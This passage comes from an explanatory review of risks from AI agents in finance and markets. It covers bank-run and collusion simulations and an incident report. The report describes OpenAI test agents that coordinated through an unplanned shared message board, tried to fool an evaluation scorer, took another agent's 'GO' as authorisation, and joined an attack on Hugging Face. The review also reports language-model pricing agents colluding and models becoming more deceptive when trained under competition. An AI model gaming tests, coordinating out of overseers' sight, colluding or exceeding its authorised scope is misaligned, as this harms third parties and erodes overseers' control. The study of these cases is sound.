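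The borrower becomes insolvent if just the first two creditors demand repayment in round 1. It has 0.2 units of cash and 9.5 units of assets, which sell for 0.70 each if sold early. It owes the two creditors 2.04 units, so it has to sell about 2.63 units of assets to pay them. That leaves 6.87 units of assets against 6.89 units of future debt, and the borrower fails the solvency test.

A third setting, crowdfunding, went better. Only 23% of projects failed to launch, probably because a backer who hesitates doesn't damage the project for everyone else.

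### Why the two studies disagree

| | Anand and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | From hopeless to strong enough to survive full redemption | Sound if enough agents stay, but unable to survive a full run |
| Information | True fundamentals, or a private estimate of them | Own position and the institution's accounts, one round late |
| Timing | One decision | Up to twelve rounds in the bank run, seven in debt rollover |
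| Repetition | Q-learning investors learn from repeated play; language models don't | The same agents decide again after seeing earlier withdrawals |
| Prompt | No basis for predicting the others | For the bank run, a reminder that heavy withdrawals may signal risk |

The bank and fund experiments differ most in their fundamentals. Fu and colleagues set up their banks so that coordination would decide the outcome, which puts them in the middle range of the fund experiment. They also tried a more favourable version with four of the models, and only 3 of 20 banks survived. Even in that version, a bank could raise only 14.3 units by selling everything, against 15 units of deposits. The high failure rate therefore doesn't contradict the finding that language models don't withdraw from a fund that can survive a full run.

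Repetition makes the middle range more dangerous. If each depositor has a 10% chance of withdrawing in every round, independently of the others, about 72% of deposits will be gone after twelve rounds, and on average the bank becomes insolvent in the eighth. Even a steady 7% chance per round would be slightly too high for the bank to survive all twelve. A fund that asks its investors only once could easily absorb withdrawals at that rate.

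The way Fu and colleagues collected decisions may add to this effect. Each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software then drew the action at random. An agent that reported 10% might have stayed if asked for a yes or no. The researchers mention a version with direct choices as a possible check, but don't report one. The random draw is unlikely to explain all the failures, because the average reported probability rose towards 53% without any commitment mechanism.

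The prompts could also matter. Fu and colleagues told each agent that it was "simulating the behavior of a single depositor", which might have led it to act like a frightened saver. An assistant managing its user's money might behave differently. No experiment has yet changed these features one at a time from one study's setup to the other's, so the relative importance of each feature is uncertain.

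### Commitments that stop a run

Fu and colleagues then let agents make promises that the software enforced. They compared three arrangements, each with a version for the bank and one for the borrower:

- Under compensated commitments, the bank offers to pay chosen depositors to stay. It pays only if it survives, but the promised money counts as a debt immediately, so each offer weakens its accounts.
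- Under centralised agreements, the bank asks for the same promise without payment. A depositor who signs can leave after giving one round's notice.
- Under participant-led coalitions, depositors form their own group. Joining locks their money in. Members can see who else has joined and how much the group holds, and can vote to tell outsiders the total. Leaving takes a three-round procedure, and nobody can rejoin.

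| Arrangement | Failed bank runs, of 35 | Failed debt rollovers, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 29 |
| Compensated commitments | 16 | 17 |
| Centralised agreements | 10 | 13 |
| Participant-led coalitions | 9 | 15 |

Coalitions cut the failure rate in bank runs from 77% to 26%, partly because they locked in deposits early. The bank fails only if more than 8.48 of its 15 units leave, so it is safe once depositors have locked in 6.52 units (43%) for the rest of the game. Coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone, close to that threshold. The remaining depositors then had much less to fear, and their reported chance of withdrawing stayed near 20%.

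Compensation did worse because it uses up banks' limited financial capacity. Banks made few offers, and these secured 8.9 units on average, compared with 10.2 under centralised agreements and 11.9 in coalitions.

Early commitment matters because a later promise can't recover assets that the bank has already sold at a loss. Across all settings and arrangements, episodes in which agents committed more than 45% within the first three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when they committed at most 10%. That comparison exaggerates the effect because the second group includes the episodes in which nobody could commit. Among bank runs in which commitment was possible, success still rose from 58% with the least early commitment to 91% with the most. Some of that increase could come from agents that trust the bank being more willing both to commit and to stay.

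Coalitions beat centralised agreements by only one bank in the table, so it doesn't firmly establish which arrangement is best. The evidence for coalitions is stronger in a harsher version that Fu and colleagues ran with four of the models, where coalitions saved 15 of 20 banks and centralised agreements saved 6. In debt rollover, however, centralised agreements saved 16 of 20 borrowers and coalitions saved 5.

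A plausible reason is that a few known creditors decide early on what happens to a borrower. The borrower can approach the two whose loans are due first, whereas a coalition has to attract them on its own. In a bank, anyone can leave at any time, so the breadth of the group matters more. Fu and colleagues suggest that which arrangement works best depends on how each one protects the vulnerable early rounds, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

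The averages also hide large differences between models. All nine banks that failed despite coalitions were in simulations using the two GPT models, where only one of ten banks survived. An operator who relied on the 26% figure could be badly misled if its customers' agents ran on either of these models. Outside a simulation, no common software controls every saver's money, so the arrangements would also need some way to enforce promises.

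### Rumours that cross between banks

Depositors in the basic version of FRAIL can't talk to each other, and they all use the same bank. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) adds social media and two more banks. Its simulation follows the crisis of March 2023. Two of the banks are modelled on Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, and the third is a safer regional bank. Each bank has 50 depositors, who see its condition, the last round's withdrawals and posts from their contacts. GPT-4.1-mini decides whether each depositor withdraws and what, if anything, the depositor posts.

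The study shows how separate channels can combine, but it doesn't directly test AI agents that manage people's money, because the language model stands in for human depositors. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the bank modelled on First Republic failed.

| Channels between depositors and banks | Failures |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| General spread of bad news between banks | 5% |
| Contacts within each bank | 5% |
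| Links between depositors of different banks | 20% |
| Links between banks and contacts within them | 65% |
| All three channels | 85% |

A link brings the alarm into the second bank, where contacts within the bank spread it. Testing each channel separately would have missed most of the danger.

Rajan and Ruaño also report that First Republic usually fails once the rate at which bad news spreads between banks passes a tipping point near 0.10. Their other figures don't fit this well. With links and contacts at their usual settings, the bank failed in 65% of runs with no general spread of news. At a rate of 0.15, it failed in 35–55% of runs, depending on the other settings. If there is a tipping point, it must depend heavily on how the depositors are connected.

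The simulation reproduces the order in which the real banks got into trouble. This is weak evidence that it is right, because Rajan and Ruaño scripted Silicon Valley Bank's decline, gave it the lowest threshold for seizure by regulators, and discounted the bad news that reached the regional bank. Their detailed results with language-model depositors come from a single run. Replacing the language model with a simple formula produced the same broad patterns, which suggests that the network and the banks' finances drive the contagion more than anything peculiar to language models.

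### Shared models and synchronised selling

Stock markets can suffer a similar rush, in which selling causes more selling. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical work, treats a shared language model as a common cause of such selling. It focuses particularly on an attacker who sets off many agents at once, and argues for hard limits on the agents' combined orders, applied before any trade takes place.

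*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested the role of shared models in a simulated market. Agents managed clients' holdings of 20 large American stocks, with market movements drawn from real returns between 1990 and 2022. The agents followed programmed rules, and Kohli used measurements of real language models to set how similar their opinions were.

Those opinions are less diverse than the number of clients suggests. In September 2026, one company had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use, so the chance that two random users had the same provider was 0.66. Kohli sets the correlation between different companies' models at 0.48, which makes the average correlation between two users' models 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66 = 0.82. Kohli also assumes that 40% of the variation in advice reflects a client's own circumstances, which reduces the correlation between two clients' advice to 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.49.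 Millions of clients therefore provide only as much diversification as 1/0.49, or about two, independent investors. An unlimited number of equally small providers would raise this to only 3.5.

In the simulation, greater concentration among providers didn't make market-wide selling worse. Most opinions are about which stock to prefer, so an agent that sells one buys another. Shared opinions can therefore crowd investors into the same few stocks without reducing their total holdings.

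Automatic risk rules caused the market-wide selling. Half the agents reduced their holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30% halved them after a client had lost more than 15%. When these rules reacted to the same fall, many agents sold across all their holdings in proportion. With 5% of the market under agents' control, their trading pushed the index down by more than 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The figure was 0.6% at a 1% share and 2.2% at a 15% share. Elsewhere, the paper gives almost 2% for what appears to be the same 5% case, so these values are rough.

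Speed also seems to matter. Agents with the same opinions caused less selling when they reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates, than when they reviewed clients continuously. At a 5% share, the continuous agents caused 1.8 times as much selling, but with only three runs the uncertainty is large (±0.8), and there may be almost no difference.

The simulation's design partly creates the distinction between opinions and risk rules, because Kohli's agents never decide for themselves to leave the stock market, as the investors in the fund experiment could. If a shared language model also chose clients' risk rules, it might give them all similar settings and so become a cause of synchronised selling.

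A shared mistake can also move the whole market. Kohli gave agents a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The index fell by at most 1.05% when the error affected only a provider with 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. When all providers received the same false news, the index fell by about 1.2%, regardless of how many providers there were. Using several providers therefore limits the damage from an error at one of them, but not from false news that reaches them all.

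### Which remedies reduce the selling

Kohli compared remedies in pairs of simulations that were otherwise identical. The table shows how each remedy changed worst-case market-wide selling at a 5% share.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) |
| Much more personal advice | +6% (±3) |
| Large random variations in agents' opinions | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
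| A cap on agents' trading once it passes a set limit | −35% (±4) |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

Making agents' opinions more varied doesn't help, because their risk rules still trigger at the same time. It can even make things slightly worse. When agents disagree about individual stocks, their trades cancel out, so those trades leave no opposing orders to absorb the selling that the rules cause.

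Which remedy works better depends on the rule that triggers selling. If all agents sold when volatility rose, varied settings reduced the selling by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. If they all sold after large losses, slower trading reduced it by 34%, and varied settings made no clear difference. According to Kohli, all agents receive the volatility signal at once, so they need to respond to it differently. Loss limits already trigger at different times because clients hold different portfolios, but each one causes a large sale, which does less damage if the agent spreads it out.

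The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients, and its cap was active on only 0.7% of days, compared with 14.6% when the cap was used alone. The cap therefore works better as a backstop than as the main defence.

Kohli replayed past market falls with such agents controlling 10% of the market, to see what they might do in a real crisis. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of 39.7%, by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, which made the final low slightly less severe. The combined remedy reduced the extra fall in 2020 to 2.5 percentage points, but the uncertainty was as large as the estimate.

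### What a simulation can say about real markets

None of the failure rates is a forecast. Fu and colleagues chose banks that a run could destroy and left out deposit insurance and central-bank loans. They warn that their results don't predict real crises. Kohli's market has no traders who try to profit from the agents' sales. Such traders could cushion a fall or deepen it by selling first. The share of the market that agents control is an assumption in every scenario.

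Testing on historical data doesn't automatically make a simulation realistic. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, reviewed trading systems built on language models and found five common flaws:

- The model may have read about the events it is supposed to predict.
- Researchers pick companies that are known to have survived.
- They tune the system to one period.
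- They ignore trading costs.
- They test in only one kind of market.

Flaws in testing can turn a loss into an apparent profit. FinMem reported a 23% return on Microsoft shares, but it lost 22% when tested over a slightly different period with costs included. None of the systems with published results met more than two of the five standards that correspond to these flaws. Kohli's replays avoid the first flaw, prior knowledge of the outcome, because their agents follow fixed rules, whereas a language model replaying March 2023 might draw on training data that describes what happened.

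Paired comparisons are more informative, because both sides share most of the unrealistic assumptions. Encouragingly, two very different simulations became more stable when agents couldn't all leave at once, either because they had committed to stay or because they spread out their trades. However, real savers may need their money immediately, and the simulations account for little of the harm that a delay would cause them.

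Simulations can also help identify what to measure. Kohli generated 240 artificial markets and tried to predict the worst selling in the second half of each from data on the first half. A measure based on agents' combined trading, price swings and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation, while concentration among AI providers explained none. The measure comes from the same theory as the simulator, so real markets would be a harder test. Testing it there would require data on how much agents buy and sell, which Kohli says don't yet exist at scale.

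## Collusion and competitive pressure in markets

In most of the simulated runs and sell-offs, the agents' principals also lost money, so they had a reason to fix the problem. Principals lack that reason when an agent makes them money at other people's expense. Even with no fault in its memory or reasoning, a pricing agent told to maximise profit does its job well if it keeps prices high, and the customers who pay those prices have no say in its instructions.

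### One market, two benchmarks

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built a simulated market that later researchers have reused. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and both set a price in every period. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the share of potential customers who buy from the first seller is

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1],

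where the 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. The seller's profit per potential customer is (p₁ − 1)q₁.

The competitive benchmark is 1.47, the price at which neither seller could earn more in a single period if it alone changed its price. The monopoly benchmark is 1.92, the price a single owner of both firms would charge. The table applies the formula to 100 potential customers.

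| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

At the monopoly price, customers pay 31% more than under competition, and 73 of the 100 buy, compared with 94 at the competitive price. Each seller could earn more for one period by undercutting the other, so high prices should last only if sellers value future profits enough for the threat of retaliation to deter them.

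### What trial and error teaches a pricing program

Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs set the prices. The programs learned by the same kind of trial and error as the investors in the mutual-fund simulation. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only both sellers' prices from the previous period. It began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. A session normally ended once neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods.

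The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

It is 0% under competition and 100% under monopoly. Across a wide range of learning settings, the programs reached 70% to 90%.

High profits alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period and observed the other's response. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its own price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3% to 4% on average.

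After a small forced price cut, both programs set prices even lower in the next period. This is consistent with punishment, since a system drifting back to its usual prices would not lower them further.

The programs also behaved much as the theory of repeated play predicts when retaliation was impossible or mattered little. Programs with no memory of past prices earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, which gave future profits less weight, reduced the profit gain to 16%.

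The main reason to doubt that pricing programs learn to collude in real shops is the time it takes. At a typical setting, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its price every minute would need about 19 months, and it would charge random prices at first. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few sellers would accept such a learning period.

### Language models that set prices

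A language model needs no such training, because the text it learned from already covers a good deal about business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) placed two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received its production cost, the last 100 periods of its own sales and both sellers' prices, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. The agents couldn't exchange messages and weren't told that their rival was a computer. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't suggest collusion.

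The researchers compared two prompts in 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability, and the other stated that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales volume. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the two benchmarks. With the profit prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' combined profits came close to the maximum.

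The undercutting prompt gave the agents no new information. When the researchers asked agents with the profit prompt whether pricing below the competitor would typically sell more, the agents said yes all 20 times. A merchant could therefore write a sensible instruction and get near-monopoly prices without wanting them.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the profit prompt with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain was about 43%, clearly above the competitive level but well below GPT-4's result. The newer agents also had a different memory design, which may explain part of the difference.

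Fish and colleagues used the prices that the GPT-4 agents chose to estimate how they reacted to a rival's price cut. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, agents with the profit prompt cut theirs by about 1 cent in the next period, and roughly half of any change in an agent's price carried over to the following period. Agents with the undercutting prompt cut theirs by only 0.2 cents.

Fish and colleagues interpret this as a system of rewards and punishments. The agents' responses go in the direction that interpretation predicts, but they are too small to fit it. A seller that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would face an average price response of less than 3 cents and would still earn about 40 per period instead of 34. An average over mostly small price changes could miss a harsher reaction to a big cut. Still, the GPT-4 agents seem to have kept prices high more because they expected a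 cut to start a price war than because they would have fought one.

Another experiment supports that reading. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting. Sentences about avoiding price wars raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Each change equals about 5% of the monopoly markup. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. One sentence in an agent's memory can evidently change its prices even when its goal stays the same.

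Fish and colleagues told agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, which should have reduced collusion by making the agents less patient. The average price barely changed, at 1.685, and price wars were 1.7 times as likely to come up in the agents' plans as under the original undercutting prompt. Mentioning the future may have led the agents to reason about it more.

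In a repeated auction, the prompt's wording again determined who benefited. Two agents bid for an item worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. When the prompt stressed the savings from lower bids, each agent's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value. When it stressed the better odds of winning from higher bids, the average profit was 0.6%, and almost all the value went to the seller.

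### Dividing the market

Sellers with several products can also avoid competition by dividing the products among themselves. Suppose two firms can both make two products at no cost, and the price of each product is 100 minus the total quantity of it on sale. If the firms compete in both products, each sells 33.3 units of each at a price of 33.3 and earns about 2,220 in total. If each firm takes one product for itself, it sells 50 units at a price of 50 and earns 2,500. Customers then pay 50% more per unit.

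A division like this is easy to monitor because either firm breaches it by selling the other's product. The firms also do not have to settle on a common price.

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested language models in a market of this type, in which firms choose quantities and total supply determines prices. The agents divided up the products. Fish and colleagues cite a similar result by Banchio and Mantegazza, who found that Q-learning bidders in a multi-item auction can divide the items among themselves. These experiments show that agents can arrive at such an arrangement, but give little evidence of how easily they would do so in a market with hundreds of products and changing costs.

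### Two routes to excess trading profits

Speculators in a financial market collude by limiting the size of their trades. Suppose two speculators know that an asset priced at 100 is worth 110, and that each unit they buy raises its price by 1. If they compete, each buys 3.3 units, the price rises to 106.7 and each earns 11.1. If each buys only 2.5 units, the price stops at 105 and each earns 12.5, but everyone else is left with a less accurate price.

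Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a richer version of this market with Q-learning speculators who know what the asset is worth. They trade alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond to the price but not to news about the asset's value. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total flow of orders. The speculators earned more than the competitive profit in a wide range of conditions, for two different reasons.

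The first is punishment. If there is little random trading, a large price movement reveals that somebody traded aggressively. The speculators trade cautiously while price movements stay moderate and aggressively after a large one, but they don't need to understand this as a threat. During learning, random trials show them that caution is more profitable after a moderate movement, and once they all trade cautiously, moderate movements become the norm. After a large movement, aggressive trading still looks best to each of them, so they all switch to it for a while.

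The other reason is a learning bias, which requires no strategy. When noise traders buy at the same time as a speculator who is buying aggressively, the price rises sharply and the speculator loses heavily. The loss discourages it from trading aggressively, just as defaults discouraged investors in the mutual-fund simulation from staying invested. The bias hurt those investors, but it benefits the speculators because they all trade cautiously.

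| | Punishment | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little random trading, and many investors who ignore news | Much random trading, or few investors who ignore news |
| Effect of more random trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of more patience | More collusion | Little change |
| Effect of fewer speculators | More collusion | More collusion |

Collusion does similar damage to the market whether it comes from retaliation or from the learning bias. Dou and colleagues report that more collusion means lower liquidity (it becomes harder to trade without moving the price), prices that reveal less about what the asset is worth, and larger pricing errors. A regulator who looked only for retaliation would miss collusion caused by the learning bias.

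Whether the learning bias counts as collusion is disputed. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for high prices that rest on rewards and punishments. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word more broadly, arguing that collusion means a secret agreement and that Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the ordinary meaning, which matters in court because antitrust enforcement mostly looks for communication or shared intent. But an investor who trades at a worse price is harmed just as much whether or not anyone planned it. Reid and colleagues avoid the problem by using "colluding" only for a pattern of behaviour and its effects.

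The more serious limitation is that these results come from simulated speculators using one simple learning method. They show that both routes exist but don't measure how much of the profit in real markets comes from them.

### Does collusion survive differences between sellers?

Collusion is easiest between identical programs in an unchanging market. Real sellers differ in their costs, software and information, and economists have long thought that such differences make it hard to agree on a price without talking. Calvano and colleagues varied these conditions one at a time.

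| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One of two sellers has half the other's cost | 76% |
| One of two sellers has a quarter of the other's cost | 71% |
| Demand varies strongly at random | 70% |

Collusion weakened in every case but never came close to disappearing. Adding sellers reduced it more than cost differences did, though part of that drop came from poorer learning. With three sellers, the profit gain rose back to almost 75% when the programs had more time to experiment. When costs differed, the seller with the higher cost got a disproportionate share of the gain, so the programs found a way to split the profit, though not one that maximised the total.

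Fish and colleagues also found prices above the competitive level when one seller had a better product, and when one agent had the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt. In the second case, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more, so firms would have some reason to switch to this more aggressive prompt. If they all did, prices would fall, but probably only to around 1.69, which is what two agents with that prompt charged.

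There is less evidence of collusion between agents that use different models or learning rules. The agents in the mixed pairing had different prompts, but both ran on GPT-4. A follow-up by Fish and colleagues found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models, which makes collusion between different models plausible but does not demonstrate it. Fish and colleagues also cite work by Asker and colleagues in which just telling Q-learning programs that customers buy less at higher prices could change the outcome substantially, as well as findings that a competitor can easily exploit such programs. The objection therefore applies most to simple programs that face a smarter rival, and least to sellers who all rent their pricing agents from a few companies.

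### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market predates language-model agents. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price records but no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred which ones did from abrupt changes in behaviour that suggest automation, such as more frequent price changes, changes of a different size and faster responses to rivals.

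Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, for instance because their local market was already becoming more profitable. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, which depends largely on decisions at headquarters.

A 2020 version of the study found a 9% increase in margins at stations with local competitors and no increase at stations without any. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. A margin is the part of the price above the station's cost, so if the margin is 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase adds a little over 2 cents to the price.

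The comparison with isolated stations is the most persuasive evidence, because those stations should have benefited too if the software raised margins just by predicting demand better. Margins also took about a year to rise after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

The study can't establish that the programs learned this, because nobody observed the software, a sudden change in pricing behaviour could have other causes, and humans may have adjusted the settings during that year. The study is good evidence that automated pricing can weaken competition between neighbours, but weaker evidence that the programs worked out a system of punishments like those in the simulations.

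Such software appears to be spreading. Fish and colleagues cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that the share of pricing jobs related to AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, though the latter is only a correlation. Fish and colleagues also report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI in pricing.

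### Competing for an audience

Too little competition harms customers through high prices, but intense competition can harm them by rewarding agents that exaggerate. If customers can't check a claim before they buy, such an agent will win sales from honest ones, and its principal will see only the better sales figures.

El and Zou tested the effect of competitive pressure on two small open language models in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and a simulated audience chose between competing versions. The researchers then trained the models on the winning versions. In the headline results, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%; vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation in election messages by 22.3%; and social media engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation in posts by 188.6%. These increases in deception and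 disinformation occurred even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful.

The experiment compared the trained models with the same models before training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of competition. A model trained to please an audience without any rival might also have begun to exaggerate. Language models played the audience, and real customers might be harder to fool, or might stop buying from a seller that had misled them. The experiment does show that training a model to say whatever sells can override an instruction to be honest.

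### Rules that make undercutting pay

A ban on agreements can do little about agents that raise prices without making one, and a seller's own checks may not help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, its answer was no. Regulating prompts would also be difficult, because the wording that raised prices most looked harmless.

The operator of an online marketplace can intervene more directly because it decides which offers customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) tests rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut prices. Its simulations with Q-learning sellers suggest that such rules can benefit both customers and the platform, but that the platform may have to consider past behaviour and treat sellers unequally.

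Past behaviour matters because collusion depends on retaliation. If a marketplace always gives the best spot to the cheapest seller, a rival can immediately match a price cut and remove its benefit. If the seller that cut its price keeps the spot for a while, the rival's response hurts it much less, so undercutting becomes worthwhile. The drawback is that the platform has to favour one seller over another that may now be just as cheap. The rule also works only where a single operator controls what customers see.

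Financial markets may need a different remedy. The results of Dou and colleagues suggest that making prices noisier, so that speculators can't tell who traded aggressively, would weaken collusion sustained by punishment but strengthen the learning bias that also leads to collusion. Having more independent speculators reduced both kinds of collusion.

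## Recorded incidents with AI agents

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI found one another during a test whose designers meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they carried out for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They could read the agents' messages and much of the agents' written reasoning, so the case shows in unusual detail how a shared memory can change what agents work towards.

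### Tasks that no model had solved

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents without some of its usual safeguards, to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

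Many of the tasks probably had no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 tasks, or 22% of the total, had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The test scored them like any other task, so an agent that honestly gave up would have failed.

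Agents with a larger budget for reasoning were also more likely to join the discussion. OpenAI set the budgets itself, so this is better evidence than a comparison of agents that happened to work for longer. But a longer run gives an agent more time to come across the others, so the larger budget may not have made any agent more willing to break rules.

### A shared memory that nobody planned

The agents worked in separate environments but shared an internal service for installing software, and they discovered that they could leave text there for others to read. OpenAI traces this practice back to May in its technical report.

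| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent that lacks a file leaves a note asking others for it. From the next day, other agents find such notes and add their own. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a message board used by agents in an ExploitGym run. They advise that the run needn't stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents brings down the shared service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the board. |
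| 8 July | Agents in a new ExploitGym run start another board. |
| 9 July | Requests for help grow into joint projects. |
| 10 July | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials that it found online. |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack. |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents. |
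| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems and connects it to the attack. |

The outage in early July was a capacity failure of the kind El Farol models describe, but the overload took down a service that people also needed.

About two days after OpenAI erased the board, agents started another. They ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier board existed, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels. Erasing the shared memory removed the messages but not the model's learned tendency to communicate this way. The agent that started the main July board had no information about a smaller one that other agents had set up five hours earlier.

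The test machines restarted from time to time, which reset an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its posts on the board intact. One agent found messages it didn't remember sending. Because of these resets, some agents kept backup notes on the board. A later group that found the board after 13 July adopted conventions the first group had invented.

However, anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, an agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that neither had wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day at least 19 had published a key for checking signatures. A valid signature proves only that a message came from the same sender as earlier ones, not that the sender has authority to issue orders. At least one agent also seems to have accepted a signature without checking it.

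### From a request for help to a work programme

The first message on the main board asked for ideas about a task that the poster had concluded was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Most of the early messages were questions and requests, and agents with the same task often worked on it together.

Help with one task was useless to agents working on a different task, but a way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. By 10 July, most of the messages were about fooling the scorer.

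About ten hours after the first message, a new agent joined the board with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes and received a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent treated at least one of those findings as settled, reasoning that it didn't need to repeat the check. It then became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it.

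In the goal-drift experiments, researchers gave a model the record of an agent that had strayed from its assigned goal. In this incident, an agent asked for such a record, adopted the aims in it and recruited other agents whose principals had given them different tasks. No one at OpenAI authorised this, but it happened within hours, too quickly to count as goal drift.

OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover them. A second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no more right to approve the action than the first. The case fits Reid and colleagues' observation that agents tend to assume requests have approval.

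### A mistaken belief about the scoring

Within hours of the first message, the agents had a way to get the correct answer to any of their tasks without solving it. They could have cheated by submitting those answers for full marks, and the consequences would probably have been limited to a set of worthless test scores.

The agents held back because they believed a correct answer wasn't enough. The ExploitGym paper describes a second check for whether the agent used the intended weakness, and the task instructions warned that other approaches would fail. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. The agents therefore spent days trying to pass a check that didn't exist, either legitimately or by deception. That work led to the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, this did not raise their scores.

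Agents passed the belief on with their notes. The founder's successor received the founder's file and a warning that the scorer was strict, and agents told newcomers not to look at the answer to their own task. They called an agent that had seen its answer "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to disqualify it.

Agents dropped other mistaken ideas quickly. When some of them blamed the restarts on programs running out of working memory, others posted counterexamples and the theory lost support. One agent predicted that the next wave of restarts would come at a particular time, and the others rejected the pattern when it didn't. Evidence soon contradicted wrong ideas about restarts but not wrong ideas about scoring, because an agent stopped running once it submitted and couldn't report its result. The group tried to learn about the scorer from agents that were about to finish, but none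 of the attempts that Wijk and colleagues describe revealed that the second check was missing.

The agents in this incident arrived at a false statement on their own, through a reasonable reading of a real document, whereas researchers planted the one in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. The error is therefore partly a common-cause error, since any agent with the same instructions and the same document could have drawn the same conclusion independently. The investigation doesn't separate this from contagion. If most agents would have reached the belief anyway, deleting the posts about it wouldn't have helped much.

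### Agents that risked their own task

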